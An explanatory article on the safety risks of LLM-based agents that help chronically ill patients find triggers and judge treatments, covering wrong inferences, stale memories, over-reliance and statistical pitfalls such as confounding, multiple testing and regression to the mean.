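# Safety risks of AI agents that help patients manage chronic illness

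## What self-management agents do and three ways they can fail

A self-management agent is software that keeps a record of a patient's condition and advises them directly over repeated sessions. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and answers in ordinary language. People with long-term conditions such as migraine, diabetes or asthma use them to work out what triggers their symptoms and to choose between treatments. Because these conditions persist, patients can use an agent for months or years. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) contrasts this with the ordinary health chatbot, which mostly gives one-off answers to isolated questions. Self-management agents keep producing interpretations and next steps, and patients may act on them before a professional has reviewed them.

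This kind of advice can go wrong in three ways. The agent can name a cause that the data do not support, it can keep acting on information about the patient that is no longer true, or the patient can rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. Doctors and patients made all of these mistakes long before such software existed, but the agent adds a memory that carries a mistake from one session into the next.

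### The work between appointments

Someone with a chronic illness sees a clinician now and then and handles the rest alone. *Pushing the Boundaries of Health Self-Management With Conversational AI* (Qama, 2026) describes how people adjust their self-management by trial and error, reading bodily cues and changing their routines when circumstances change. Researchers sometimes call self-management a "management career", according to *Using a Large Language Model to Support Thematic Analysis of Patient Experiences* (2026). It includes taking medication, watching symptoms, dealing with insurers and, often, deciding what to do when the treatment advice for one condition conflicts with the advice for another.

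Much of self-management is reasoning from poor evidence. The patient notices a pattern (bad days seem to follow dairy, or short nights), tries a change, judges whether it helped, and decides whether the latest symptom needs a doctor. A trigger is a food, activity, exposure or bodily state that brings on or worsens a symptom. An ordinary week contains dozens of possible triggers, and several change at once. The patient has only one body to observe, and usually nobody to check the reasoning with in the evening. Qama expects people to bring this kind of thinking to a chatbot, talking through "what-if" scenarios as well as looking up facts.

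### The working loop

Consumer companies describe their agents' features more readily than how the agents work, so an open system is easier to follow. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a health agent that runs on the user's own hardware and reads smartwatch data. Most agents of this type would follow a similar cycle.

1. The agent collects data. The watch records heart rate, blood oxygen, sleep and workouts, and the phone relays the readings in batches. The patient supplies in chat what no sensor can see, such as pain or what was for lunch. Some commercial products also draw on hospital records.
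2. It stores them. HiMe keeps one database per user, which holds the sensor readings next to the agent's memory, a profile of the user, past reports and scheduled tasks. The profile is plain text, and the agent edits it.
3. Something wakes the language model: a message from the user, a scheduled task, or a cheap statistical alarm that watches the stream of readings and fires when one looks unusual.
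4. The model queries the data over several steps and settles on a reading of what they mean. This is the hypothesis, whether or not the model labels it as one.
5. It advises, through a chat reply, a report, a notification or a new health plan.
6. The patient acts or doesn't, and the result comes back as new readings and new complaints. The agent updates its memory and profile, and the next pass starts from the updated version.

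Before HiMe turns a hypothesis into advice, a checking program compares every number in the outgoing message with the database query behind it. This should catch an invented average heart rate, but not a wrong explanation of a correct one. Reporting numbers and interpreting them are quite separate skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 94% of numerical questions about the wearable data correctly, but scored only 14.6% when its summaries of a person's fatigue, readiness and stress, based on the same kind of data, were compared with what the person had reported. The best model scored 46%. A language model did the scoring, and part of the gap may come from the sensors, because a watch may not record enough to show how tired someone feels. A patient reading the summary can't tell whether an error comes from the model or the sensors.

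Liu and colleagues also ran five-turn conversations in which later turns depended on earlier ones. To count as flawless, a session needed every turn to be correct and every message to reach the right component of the program. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 98% of turns correctly, but only 37% of its sessions were flawless, and the best of the 22 models reached 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound over the session, but their figures suggest a different cause for Gemini. If 2% of turns are wrong, at most about one five-turn session in ten can contain a wrong turn, so most of the flawed sessions must have failed because a message reached the wrong component. The test is also very short compared with the years a patient may spend using an agent.

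### Where the failures enter

A wrong inference is a conclusion about a trigger or treatment that the patient's data do not support. It occurs when the agent forms its hypothesis. Suppose a man with migraine mentions two attacks that followed red wine, and the agent names wine as the trigger. He may also have slept badly on both nights, or drunk wine on ten other evenings without an attack and not thought to mention it. The agent saves to memory that red wine triggers his migraines. At the next session, it treats this as a fact about him, with no record that the conclusion was based on only two evenings.

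From here the mistake tends to go uncorrected, because the agent's advice, unlike a weather forecast, changes the data it will learn from. He gives up wine as advised, so the record never includes evenings when he drank wine and had no headache, which would have counted against the idea. If the attacks become less frequent for some unrelated reason, the advice gets the credit.

Even a correct inference can become outdated. A stale assumption is a belief about the patient that was reasonable when formed, is no longer true, and still shapes the advice. It arises when the agent reads an old entry from memory without checking whether it still holds. The man might start a preventive drug in June that makes wine harmless to him. Or the drug might help until autumn and then stop helping, which is called loss of response, while his profile still lists it as the treatment that works. When nine people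 used HiMe for two months, a few had a mild version of this problem, finding that its scheduled plans were slow to adapt after their routine changed. They still rated the fit of their plans at 4 out of 5, though this was the lowest of the five ratings. The group was tiny and self-selected, and a late change to an exercise plan is much less serious than a late change of drug.

Over-reliance occurs on the patient's side of the loop, between the advice and the next observation. Patients over-rely on an agent when they follow its advice, or give up their own checks and medical contact, more than the advice's accuracy warrants. The man stops keeping his headache diary because the agent keeps track, and he misses the neurology appointment. Either the diary or the appointment might have revealed that the wine theory was wrong or that the drug had become less effective. But dropping the diary may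 be sensible if the agent is accurate enough, so behaviour alone can't establish over-reliance. That also requires knowing how often the agent is right, which hardly anyone knows for advice about a single patient's triggers.

### What is on the market in late 2026

The best-known product is ChatGPT's health feature, whose short history is relevant to the memory problem. OpenAI began rolling out a first version in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. The company told users in a help page, *What is ChatGPT Health*, that their health chats, memories and files would stay apart from the rest of ChatGPT. Hospital records came through a partner company, b.well, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explains. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. On July 23 the company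 therefore began a wider release to US adults, on free and paid plans, in which the model can use linked health data in any conversation.

The current version covers most of the loop. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026 users could connect records from supported US hospital systems and Apple Health, including data from wearables such as Oura and Garmin. The model can compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. It can also send unprompted updates when new records arrive or a new trend appears in the Apple Health data. With memory switched on, conversations that use health data can create memories for later chats, but the synced data do not create memories directly. A patient's passing guess about a trigger could therefore plausibly become a lasting memory, while a synced lab value would not become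 one directly.

OpenAI warns in its launch post that a medication may remain listed after the patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to report changes. They can mark a drug as no longer current, or tell the model in chat and get a confirmation. The correction changes only the ChatGPT profile, not the hospital's record. Permissions have also loosened. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records. Since September, a new connection has followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", the option after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions" in the menu. Presumably many users now see no prompt when ChatGPT uses an old record in an answer.

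Competitors have launched similar products. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* lists Microsoft's Copilot Health among the launches since December 2025. In March 2026, Amazon added a health assistant that explains records, manages prescriptions and books appointments, according to the news site TribLive. Fitbit's coach, built on Google's Gemini, has been in public preview since October 2025, at first for some paying US subscribers with Android phones.

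These are general chatbots or models with health features added. Apps built for a specific condition are narrower. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care*, a 2026 review, lists their usual functions as medication reminders, symptom monitoring, lifestyle coaching, psychological support and education. Some follow hand-written rules and use no LLM. An app that asks the same question every evening will probably build a more even record than a chatbot the patient uses mainly on bad days.

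An insulin calculator uses a set formula to work out how many units to take from a glucose reading and the carbohydrate in a meal. Regulators generally treat such dosing software as a medical device. A general chatbot will also accept those two numbers if someone types them in. In *DTN UK statement on large language models*, written for a British diabetes technology network, Street (2026) tells clinicians to warn patients against relying on AI for time-sensitive decisions, especially insulin adjustments. OpenAI states that its health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

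Labels of that kind are a less reliable guide to risk than they seem. Xie and colleagues place functions on a continuum of risk, with health education and visit preparation at the low end and medication advice and chronic disease management towards the high end. They point out that a single session can span several points on this continuum. For example, a patient might start by asking about sleep and later ask about halving a dose.

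### How many people use AI for health, and what draws them

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to figure out what was causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy nonprofit, found in May that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

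Figures for people with chronic conditions are much harder to find. The closest come from *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults by Rock Health, a digital health venture fund. It found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information, and that users and non-users reported a similar burden of chronic conditions. If the burden is about equal in the two groups, then about a third of chronically ill adults had used one. Users were far younger than non-users, and younger people generally have fewer chronic illnesses, so the similar burden suggests that within any one age group, chronically ill people were more likely to be users. Among those who used chatbots for health, 64% did so at least weekly. These figures don't show how many people have kept one continuous record with one agent for a year. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that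 "next to nothing" is known about patients who use AI on their own initiative.

Speed is the main attraction of using AI for health information. In KFF's poll of February and March 2026, 65% of users gave quick or immediate information as a major reason. Nearly one in five said they could not afford to see a provider, and almost as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. AI may also make the visits themselves go better. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports on a late 2025 survey by the polling firm Gallup and the nonprofit West Health, in which 59% of recent users did research with AI before seeing a doctor and 46% felt more confident when talking to a provider. A clear timeline is useful to a patient who has several overlapping conditions and a fifteen-minute appointment, and preparing one is among the safer tasks for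 an LLM.

In Pew's survey, 95% of chatbot users found the information at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because a patient who followed bad advice and then happened to improve would also call it helpful. Mistakes about when to seek care can do the most harm. In one test, ChatGPT Health missed the seriousness of just over half the emergencies, according to AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice*.

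In KFF's survey, 58% of users who asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But in the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks too high, since West Health (2026) estimates that about 66 million people have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Some of the skipped visits were no doubt unnecessary. More worryingly, 18% of AI users in Rock Health's survey said they had adjusted a medication after consulting a chatbot. The figure does not separate changes a doctor approved from those patients made alone.

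## Statistical theory on why a symptom diary can point to the wrong trigger

Suppose the man with migraine stops relying on memory and keeps a diary. For 100 days he records how he slept, what he ate and drank, and whether he had a headache, and his agent searches the entries for triggers. This is much better evidence than two remembered evenings of red wine, but it can still point to the wrong trigger, even if every entry is true. (The figures for his diary are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

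### Coffee after a bad night

He drank extra coffee on 35 of the 100 days and had a headache on 11 of those 35 (31%). He had a headache on 8 of the other 65 days (12%). Coffee stops looking like a strong trigger once he sorts the days by how he slept.

| | Extra coffee | No extra coffee |
|---|---|---|
| After a poor night | 10 headaches in 25 days (40%) | 2 in 5 days (40%) |
| After a good night | 1 in 10 days (10%) | 6 in 60 days (10%) |
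| All days | 11 in 35 days (31%) | 8 in 65 days (12%) |

A poor night's sleep raises the patient's risk of a headache and also makes him want coffee, so coffee and headaches occur together. Once sleep is held constant, coffee makes no difference to his risk. This is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the suspected trigger and the symptom. LITFL's *Headache triggers*, a guide for clinicians, suggests asking whether a patient who blames caffeine had been drinking more of it to overcome fatigue.

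Sorting can only account for factors recorded in the diary. If he had never recorded his sleep, no analysis of the entries could have shown that coffee wasn't the trigger. Even with sleep recorded, the comparison after poor nights includes only five days without extra coffee, and one more day with a headache among them would have raised the headache rate from 40% to 60%.

### Early symptoms that look like causes

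A migraine attack can begin hours or days before the headache, with a premonitory phase in which people may become tired, irritable, sensitive to light or hungry for particular foods. Suppose the man craves chocolate at three in the afternoon, eats some, and has a headache by ten. The diary correctly shows that he ate chocolate before the headache, but the attack had already begun before he ate it. *Primary headache disorders* (2019) says such patients link chocolate to migraine correctly but "for a completely wrong reason".

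*Are some patient-perceived migraine triggers simply early manifestations of the attack?* (Karsan, Bose and colleagues, 2021) examines how often this might happen. The researchers asked 53 people about their triggers and early symptoms, then gave them nitroglycerin, a drug that can provoke migraine, and observed what came before the headache. People who blamed food were more likely to have food cravings before an attack, and people who blamed light were more likely to be bothered by it early on. The agreement was only fair, though (0.4 for food and 0.3 for light, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the food result disappeared in the provoked attacks, when few people had cravings.

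A larger interview study of 632 people, *Overlap between perceived triggers, premonitory symptoms and symptom persistence across migraine phases* (2025), found the same pattern. Those who named loud noise as a trigger had about four times the odds of being sensitive to noise before the headache, and for bright light the odds were nearly three times as high. This fits the idea that patients mistake symptoms for causes but doesn't prove it, because someone who is always sensitive to light might well report both. In *Insights from triggers and prodromal symptoms on how migraine attacks start*, Sebastianelli (2024) thinks that most of the confusion comes from misread symptoms and a minority from real triggers.

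Better sensors won't necessarily distinguish a trigger from an early sign of an attack. *mBrain*, a 2022 paper describing an app and wearable system meant to detect personal triggers, says doctors and patients find the two hard to separate. A watch might show that a patient slept badly the night before an attack, but it can't show whether the bad night caused the attack or was the first part of it.

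The same reversal of cause and effect can make something harmless look protective. If a patient skips the gym whenever he feels an attack coming, exercise will seem to prevent migraine. Donoghue, Peris and colleagues give this warning in an abstract for the *11th European Headache Federation Congress* (2017), after finding at least one apparent "protector" in 84% of 557 diary keepers. This reversal may also explain part of a result from Casanova, Vives-Mestres and colleagues (2023), in *The role of avoiding known triggers, embracing protectors*. In 90-day diaries from 1,125 people, 24 of 47 supposed triggers were associated with a lower risk of attack more often than a higher one, and chocolate, alcohol and caffeine were among the clearest cases.

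### Delays, gaps and avoidance

Symptoms can appear well after their trigger. *To Eat or Not to eat* (Nowaczewska, Wiciński and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks people blame on food usually come 12 to 24 hours after eating. If chocolate eaten only on Monday caused a headache on Tuesday, an agent comparing chocolate and headaches on the same day would count Tuesday as a day with a headache but no chocolate. A real trigger could then look harmless, or even protective.

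The time window chosen between a suspected trigger and an attack can change the result. Curelator, which makes the migraine diary app N1-Headache, reports a study of 487 people and 40,165 diary days. In that study, drinking alcohol made no difference to the risk of an attack the next day, but the odds of an attack were 25% lower two days after drinking. This does not show that alcohol prevents migraine, since people may drink less when they already feel slightly unwell.

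Missing entries would matter less if they were missing at random. Suppose the man eats chocolate on a quarter of all days, whether or not he has a headache. On 20 headache days, he searches his memory and records all five times he ate it. On 80 ordinary days, he has no reason to think about it and records only eight of the 20 times. The diary shows headaches on five of 13 chocolate days (38%) and on 15 of the remaining 87 (17%). Although every entry is true, the association comes entirely from the 12 times he ate chocolate and didn't record it.

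*Analysis of Trigger Factors in Episodic Migraineurs*, a 2016 study of 62 smartphone diary users, found that people noted at least one trigger on 66% of headache days and 26% of other days. Selective logging could explain part of this gap, but real triggers would produce a gap too, and the figures can't show how much comes from each. Many people also stop keeping a diary before it is much use. In another study that Curelator lists, only 32% of 1,561 people completed 90 days, and the more anxious were less likely to finish.

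Avoidance creates a different kind of gap, because once he gives up wine, he records no more evenings when he drank it. If he wrongly believes a food is safe, he will probably find out, because he keeps eating it. But if he wrongly believes it is a trigger, he stops eating it, so the diary gets no new entries that could correct him.

A short run of bad luck can make a harmless food look like a trigger. If a patient has a headache on 20% of days, at random, then any new food has a 4% chance of coming just before a headache on both of the first two occasions he tries it. Across 20 harmless foods, the chance that this happens with at least one is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. If two headaches are enough for him to give up a food, he'll probably give up at least one for no reason, and he could go on blaming it for years.

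### Twenty harmless candidates

The usual statistical test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless candidate as a trigger. That may be acceptable for a single candidate. With 20 harmless candidates, each tested independently, the chance that every test correctly comes back negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false trigger is about 64%.

The delays make this worse. If the agent checks each of 20 candidate triggers against headaches on the same day, the next day and the day after, it runs 60 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. They overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Candidates are easy to find, because people have proposed hundreds of migraine triggers (Turner, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Trigger Surprisal and Future Headache Activity*) and a smartwatch adds more.

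Peris, Donoghue and colleagues (2017), in *Towards improved migraine management*, tested 33 factors in each of 326 patients and found about four associations per patient. At the 5% level, 33 factors unrelated to attacks would produce an average of 1.65 associations by chance, so some of the four are probably real, but perhaps not all. MedUni Vienna's *Triggers for migraine attacks determined for individual patients* presents the study as a step towards personal treatment, because every factor correlated with attacks in at least some patients, while only eight did so in the group as a whole. But even if no factor were related to attacks in anyone, each would test positive in about 16 of the 326 patients.

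The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, a result would count only if chance would produce it no more than 0.25% of the time, which brings the risk of any false alarm back to about 5%. But this makes real triggers harder to find, and one patient's diary already contains little data. For example, if a patient eats a food on ten days out of 90 and it doubles his risk of a headache from 15% to 30%, he would have on average three headaches on those ten days instead of one and a half. No sensible test could reliably detect that difference, so a diary can easily miss a real trigger while reporting a false one.

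### Bad days that improve on their own

Treatments raise another problem, because people tend to start them when they feel worst. Suppose the man's headaches become almost daily, with pain that averages 5 out of 10. On a day when it reaches 8, he starts a supplement that the agent has suggested. The correlation between his scores on one day and the next is 0.4, so a bad day tells him something about tomorrow, but not much. If his condition is otherwise steady, his expected score for the next day is:

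usual pain + correlation × (today's pain − usual pain) = 5 + 0.4 × (8 − 5) = 6.2

He can expect to improve by 1.8 points even if the supplement does nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. A supplement that made his pain half a point worse would still leave him at 6.7, and he would probably think it had helped. The expected improvement also grows with time. If the correlation falls to 0.16 after two days (0.4 × 0.4), his expected score by then is about 5.5.

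Researchers face the same problem when they study groups of patients. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a 2025 paper on pain trials in rheumatic diseases, notes that people may be more likely to volunteer when their pain is high, and that many trials require a minimum level of pain to enter.

An allergy study from August 2026, *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months*, contains an extreme example. Patients' scores for symptoms and medicine use before treatment were almost useless for predicting their final scores, with a slope of 0.05, compared with 0.4 in the man's case. Patients who started with low scores got worse by 62% on average, while those who started higher improved by 29% on the same type of treatment. Percentages exaggerate a rise from a low starting point, but an agent tracking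 one of these patients could easily have credited or blamed the injections for what was mostly a return to average.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (2013) recommends looking at periods without any intervention, or at a control group. A single patient has no control group, but his diary may have earlier entries to compare against. If it contains ten days when his pain was at 8 and he started no new treatment, the agent can check how his pain changed after each one. If it usually fell to about 6, a fall to 6 after the supplement is no evidence that the supplement works.

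### Believed triggers against diaries and deliberate exposure

When researchers check patients' suspected triggers against daily records, they fail to confirm most of them. In another abstract from the *11th European Headache Federation Congress*, Donoghue, Boucher and colleagues asked 488 people with migraine which triggers they suspected, then had them keep a diary for 90 days. The average person suspected 23. The diaries linked fewer than three of these to attacks, showed no association for 14, and held too little data to judge another five. The diaries also revealed about one trigger per person that the patient had not suspected.

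A later study with a similar design, reported in Physician's Weekly, found an average of 28 suspected triggers, of which 2.2 were associated with a higher risk of attacks. Neck pain was confirmed most often, in 39% of those who suspected it. But neck pain may be an early symptom of an attack rather than a trigger. Schulte, Jürgens and May (2015), in *Photo-, osmo- and phonophobia in the premonitory phase of migraine*, found that a tense neck was among the most common early symptoms of migraine in 1,010 patients.

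These results may overstate how often patients suspect the wrong trigger. Ninety days is too short to rule out a modest effect, so some triggers classed as "no association" are real ones that the diary missed. Donoghue also worked for Curelator, which makes the diary app and has a commercial interest in showing that patients can't find their triggers without help.

Deliberate exposure avoids many of the diary's problems because the researcher decides when the exposure happens. For *Provocation of migraine with aura using natural trigger factors* (2013), Hougaard and colleagues recruited 27 people who said that hard exercise or light set off their migraine with aura, which involves temporary disturbances of vision or sensation. The researchers exposed them to exercise, to bright, flashing and flickering light, or to both. The light sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes per stimulus, according to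 Live Science. Three people had a migraine with aura, and three others had one without aura. Nobody had an attack after light alone. A single session would not reveal a trigger that works only after a bad night or a missed meal, but these patients had believed that their triggers always or often caused attacks.

Nowaczewska and colleagues found three trials that compared chocolate with a placebo, and none showed a significant difference in attacks. One headache specialist writing in Practical Neurology (2022) still lists chocolate among their own triggers, "despite the negative study".

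Expecting a food to cause harm can itself produce symptoms, which is called a nocebo effect. Seiler, Rueda and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, tested people with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) who felt better on a gluten-free diet. According to HealthDay's *Wheat, gluten may be safe to consume for many with IBS* (2025), each of 29 participants ate cereal bars containing wheat, gluten or neither for a week at a time, in random order, with two-week breaks in between. They reacted similarly to all three. A nocebo effect could mislead an agent as well as a patient. Once the agent has told someone that gluten is a trigger, symptoms after they accidentally eat bread will look like confirmation, even if expectation caused them.

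Some suspected triggers are real. *Triggers, Protectors, and Predictors in Episodic Migraine*, a 2018 review, lists fasting, the days before a period and the let-down after stress as verified triggers. *Non-Coeliac Wheat Sensitivity* (2025) reports that a subset of patients got worse on gluten in some blinded trials. *Salt as a Trigger for Atrial Tachycardia/Fibrillation* describes a study that tested seven commonly blamed triggers for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and found that only alcohol raised the risk. A patient's suspicion is therefore worth testing, but such suspicions are wrong too often to be accepted without a test.

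### The cost of a false trigger

The most obvious harm is needless restriction. As many as eight in ten people with migraine avoid physical activity for fear of an attack, according to The Hospitalist's *Identifying Acute Migraine Triggers*, although doctors recommend exercise to help manage the condition. Advanced Science News' *How expectations influence symptoms of gluten sensitivity* notes that gluten-free diets carry a higher risk of nutritional deficiencies. Nowaczewska and colleagues also raise the possibility that avoiding a trigger makes people more sensitive to it, which would make a false belief partly true.

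Mistakes about medicines are more dangerous. The man takes a painkiller when a headache starts, so his diary will link painkillers with headaches almost perfectly. In his case the headaches prompt the painkillers, but using painkillers too often can also cause headaches, and a simple count can't distinguish the two. People also blame tablets for symptoms that would have occurred anyway, as a blinded trial of cholesterol-lowering statins showed. An agent that agrees with them may lead them to stop taking a drug they need.

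Blaming the wrong trigger can also end the search for the real one. If the man cuts out coffee and thinks the problem is solved, nobody looks into why he sleeps so badly. Someone with bowel symptoms may have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. If they give up gluten before seeing a doctor, the standard blood test for the disease can be falsely negative.

### Is a cheap avoidance worth trying anyway?

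Weak evidence may still be enough reason to give up chocolate if doing so is easy and the patient can start eating it again at any time. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that chocolate causes two of his attacks each month. A month without it would then prevent 0.2 attacks on average, which many people with migraine would consider worthwhile. Another specialist argues in Practical Neurology that looking for triggers can also give patients a sense of control, but warns that too much attention to them can add to guilt.

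Avoiding every suspected trigger becomes a worse trade-off as the list grows. Someone who avoids 23 suspected triggers may have given up alcohol, travel and exercise, even if each restriction seemed minor at the time. One month is also too short to test reliably whether avoiding a food helps. If a patient's attacks occur at random and average six a month, he will have four or fewer in about 29% of months even without changing what he eats. If he starts avoiding a food after an especially bad month, regression to the mean makes it even more likely that the change will falsely appear to work.

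An avoidance is also harder to reverse than the argument assumes. Seiler, Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Diet Trigger Disclosure on Behaviour*, told 25 IBS patients how they had reacted to the blinded wheat, gluten and gluten-free bars. A month later, none had changed their diet. Among those who had not reacted to wheat or gluten, median belief in the gluten-free diet fell only from 80% to 71%. Most had already followed the diet for a long time, so a week-old belief may be easier to change.

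That is a good reason to set an end date at the start. For people who suspect gluten, Gut Microbiota for Health's *Why gluten and wheat may not be the dietary villains* passes on the advice to rule out coeliac disease first and then consider a short reintroduction with a dietitian, instead of avoiding gluten for life. For chocolate, the agent could save "no chocolate until 1 March, then eat it again and compare" to its memory instead of "chocolate is a trigger". Stopping a prescribed drug, skipping meals or giving up exercise carries more risk, and weak evidence from a diary doesn't justify any of them.

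## Theory on revising a belief when a treatment stops working

Suppose the man with migraine starts a preventive drug in June, and it halves his headaches by August. His agent saves "the preventive works" to his profile. In October the headaches come back.

October may just have been a bad month, so the agent has to work out whether anything has really changed. If something has, the agent also has to work out why, because the possible causes call for conflicting remedies. If the patient has been forgetting his tablets, he should go back to taking them. But if the drug no longer works, taking it more regularly will only prolong the side effects.

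### Why a benefit fades

Some of the best figures on loss of response come from Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Chanchlani, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms and management of loss of response to anti-TNF therapy*, followed 1,610 British patients starting infliximab or adalimumab, two antibody drugs that block an inflammatory protein, TNF. Among the patients whom infliximab helped at first, an estimated 34% lost the benefit within one year, 55% within two and 60% within three, so a drug that has worked for two years can still stop working in the third. With adalimumab, the share rose from 47% to 68% during the third year, although this estimate is rough because few patients were left by then.

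These figures depend on what counts as a loss. Chanchlani and colleagues counted patients whose returning symptoms led to stronger treatment or surgery, or who left the study because treatment had failed. *Analysis of the use of monoclonal antibodies* gives a lower rate for Crohn's disease, 13% to 20% of patients a year.

One cause is that the immune system can make antibodies against the drug, which block it or speed its removal from the blood. In the British study, 48% of infliximab patients and 30% of adalimumab patients had such antibodies when they lost response, so many of the losses need another explanation. *Optimizing the use of biological therapy in patients with inflammatory bowel disease* lists several. The body may clear the drug faster for other reasons, the inflammation may switch to a pathway that the drug doesn't block, or the patient may have an infection or a narrowed bowel.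 Some patients have functional symptoms, which resemble those of irritable bowel syndrome and can occur without active inflammation, so the drug may still be working for them.

Other treatments weaken because the body or mind gets used to them, which doctors call tolerance when the treatment is a drug. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) models health messages as losing effect with each repetition and regaining some of it after a rest. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that a phone app's prompts to exercise could even become counterproductive. If an effect can recover, the belief that a treatment no longer works can also become outdated.

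A placebo response can also fade. If part of the man's improvement in July came from expecting the drug to work, his headaches may increase as the novelty wears off, even though the drug's own effect stays the same. Regression to the mean may also have made the drug look more effective at first than it was.

Or his life may have changed. If he started night shifts in September, he might have eight headaches a month on the drug but fourteen without it. In that case, the drug is as useful as ever, and stopping it would be a mistake. His diary can't show this, because it doesn't record how he would feel without the drug.

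### Relief from each attack, and more attacks

A painkiller can relieve every headache while making headaches more frequent, which is a harder failure to notice. Melchior, Carlsen and Jensen (2026) estimate in *Medication-overuse headache* that over 60 million people have this disorder. Doctors diagnose it when someone with an existing headache disorder has headaches on at least 15 days a month and has overused painkillers for more than three months. Overuse means taking opioids, combination painkillers or triptans (drugs for migraine attacks) on at least 10 days a month, or simple painkillers such as paracetamol on at least 15 days a month.

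Suppose (with invented figures again) that the man has six headache days a month, and that a tablet reduces the pain from 7 out of 10 to 3. An agent that scores the tablet by the pain it removes gives it four points for each headache day, or 24 a month. A year later he has 16 headache days a month, the tablet still reduces the pain from 7 to 3, and its score has risen to 64. But his remaining pain has risen from 18 points a month to 48, which is more than the 42 he would have had from six untreated headache days. The agent keeps recommending the tablet because the tablet's score is higher than before.

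Stopping the painkillers looks bad on the same measure because headaches often get worse in the first days of withdrawal. People may also feel sick, restless or anxious. Koonalintip, Phillips and Wakerley (2024), in *Medication-Overuse Headache*, report that most patients benefit from 8 to 12 weeks with few or no painkillers, but many find this hard. An agent that judged the attempt after a week would probably tell him to go back to the tablets.

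Doctors still argue about how much of the harm comes from the painkillers. Overuse may be partly a sign that the illness is getting worse, and regression to the mean may explain some of the improvement after withdrawal. Melchior and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which withdrawal plus a preventive drug worked better than the preventive drug alone. Regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally, but the patients presumably knew whether they were withdrawing, so expectation could explain some of the difference.

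An agent can help here without settling the argument, by tracking how many days a month the man takes the tablet. Melchior and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which simple advice from family doctors cut patients' painkiller use from 22 days a month to 6. The agent could give a similar warning at eight or nine days, before he reaches the limit for triptans. It should also judge the tablet by comparing his headache days per month with those from before he began taking it so often. That comparison requires old data, so deleting past records to avoid outdated assumptions is risky.

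### How quickly to forget

Return to the preventive drug, and suppose the agent marks each week as good or bad. The drug seems to help in 80% of the first 50 weeks, and then the rate drops to 40%. If the agent averages over the whole record, the average after *n* further weeks is:

(40 + 0.4*n*) / (50 + *n*)

This average takes another 50 weeks to fall to 60%. The agent would keep reporting for most of a year that the drug helps in well over half of all weeks. An average over only the last 10 weeks drops by four percentage points a week as each new week replaces an old one, so it reaches 60% after about five weeks.

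The faster average is also much more likely to give a false alarm. If the drug still helps in 80% of weeks, a 10-week stretch will show 60% or less about 12% of the time. Other window lengths involve the same trade-off between speed and false alarms.

| Weeks in the average | Weeks after the drop until the average reaches 60% | Chance of 60% or less with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 3 | 26% |
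| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 10 | 3% |
| All (50 before the drop) | 50 | 0.1% |

The chances in the last column apply to a single check. Fifty weeks without any change contain five separate 10-week stretches, and the chance that at least one shows 60% or less is about 48%. An agent that checked every week would be wrong even more often, and it might tell a patient to stop taking a drug that still works.

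Discounting reduces the influence of old results gradually. The agent keeps every result but multiplies its weight by, say, 0.9 every week, so a result from ten weeks ago counts about a third as much as today's. In the example, this weighted average takes six or seven weeks to fall to 60%. With no change, it is that low only 2% to 3% of the time. Discounting is therefore about as reliable as the 20-week window and noticeably faster.

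Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and learns only about the one they choose, like a patient with several possible treatments. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed both windows and discounting when the options change abruptly. They also proved that a method that learns almost as fast as possible when the options stay the same must do badly when they change, because it tries the apparently worse options too rarely to detect quickly when one becomes the best. A patient who gave up a treatment three years ago could likewise miss that it has become the best option, but trying it again may carry medical risks.

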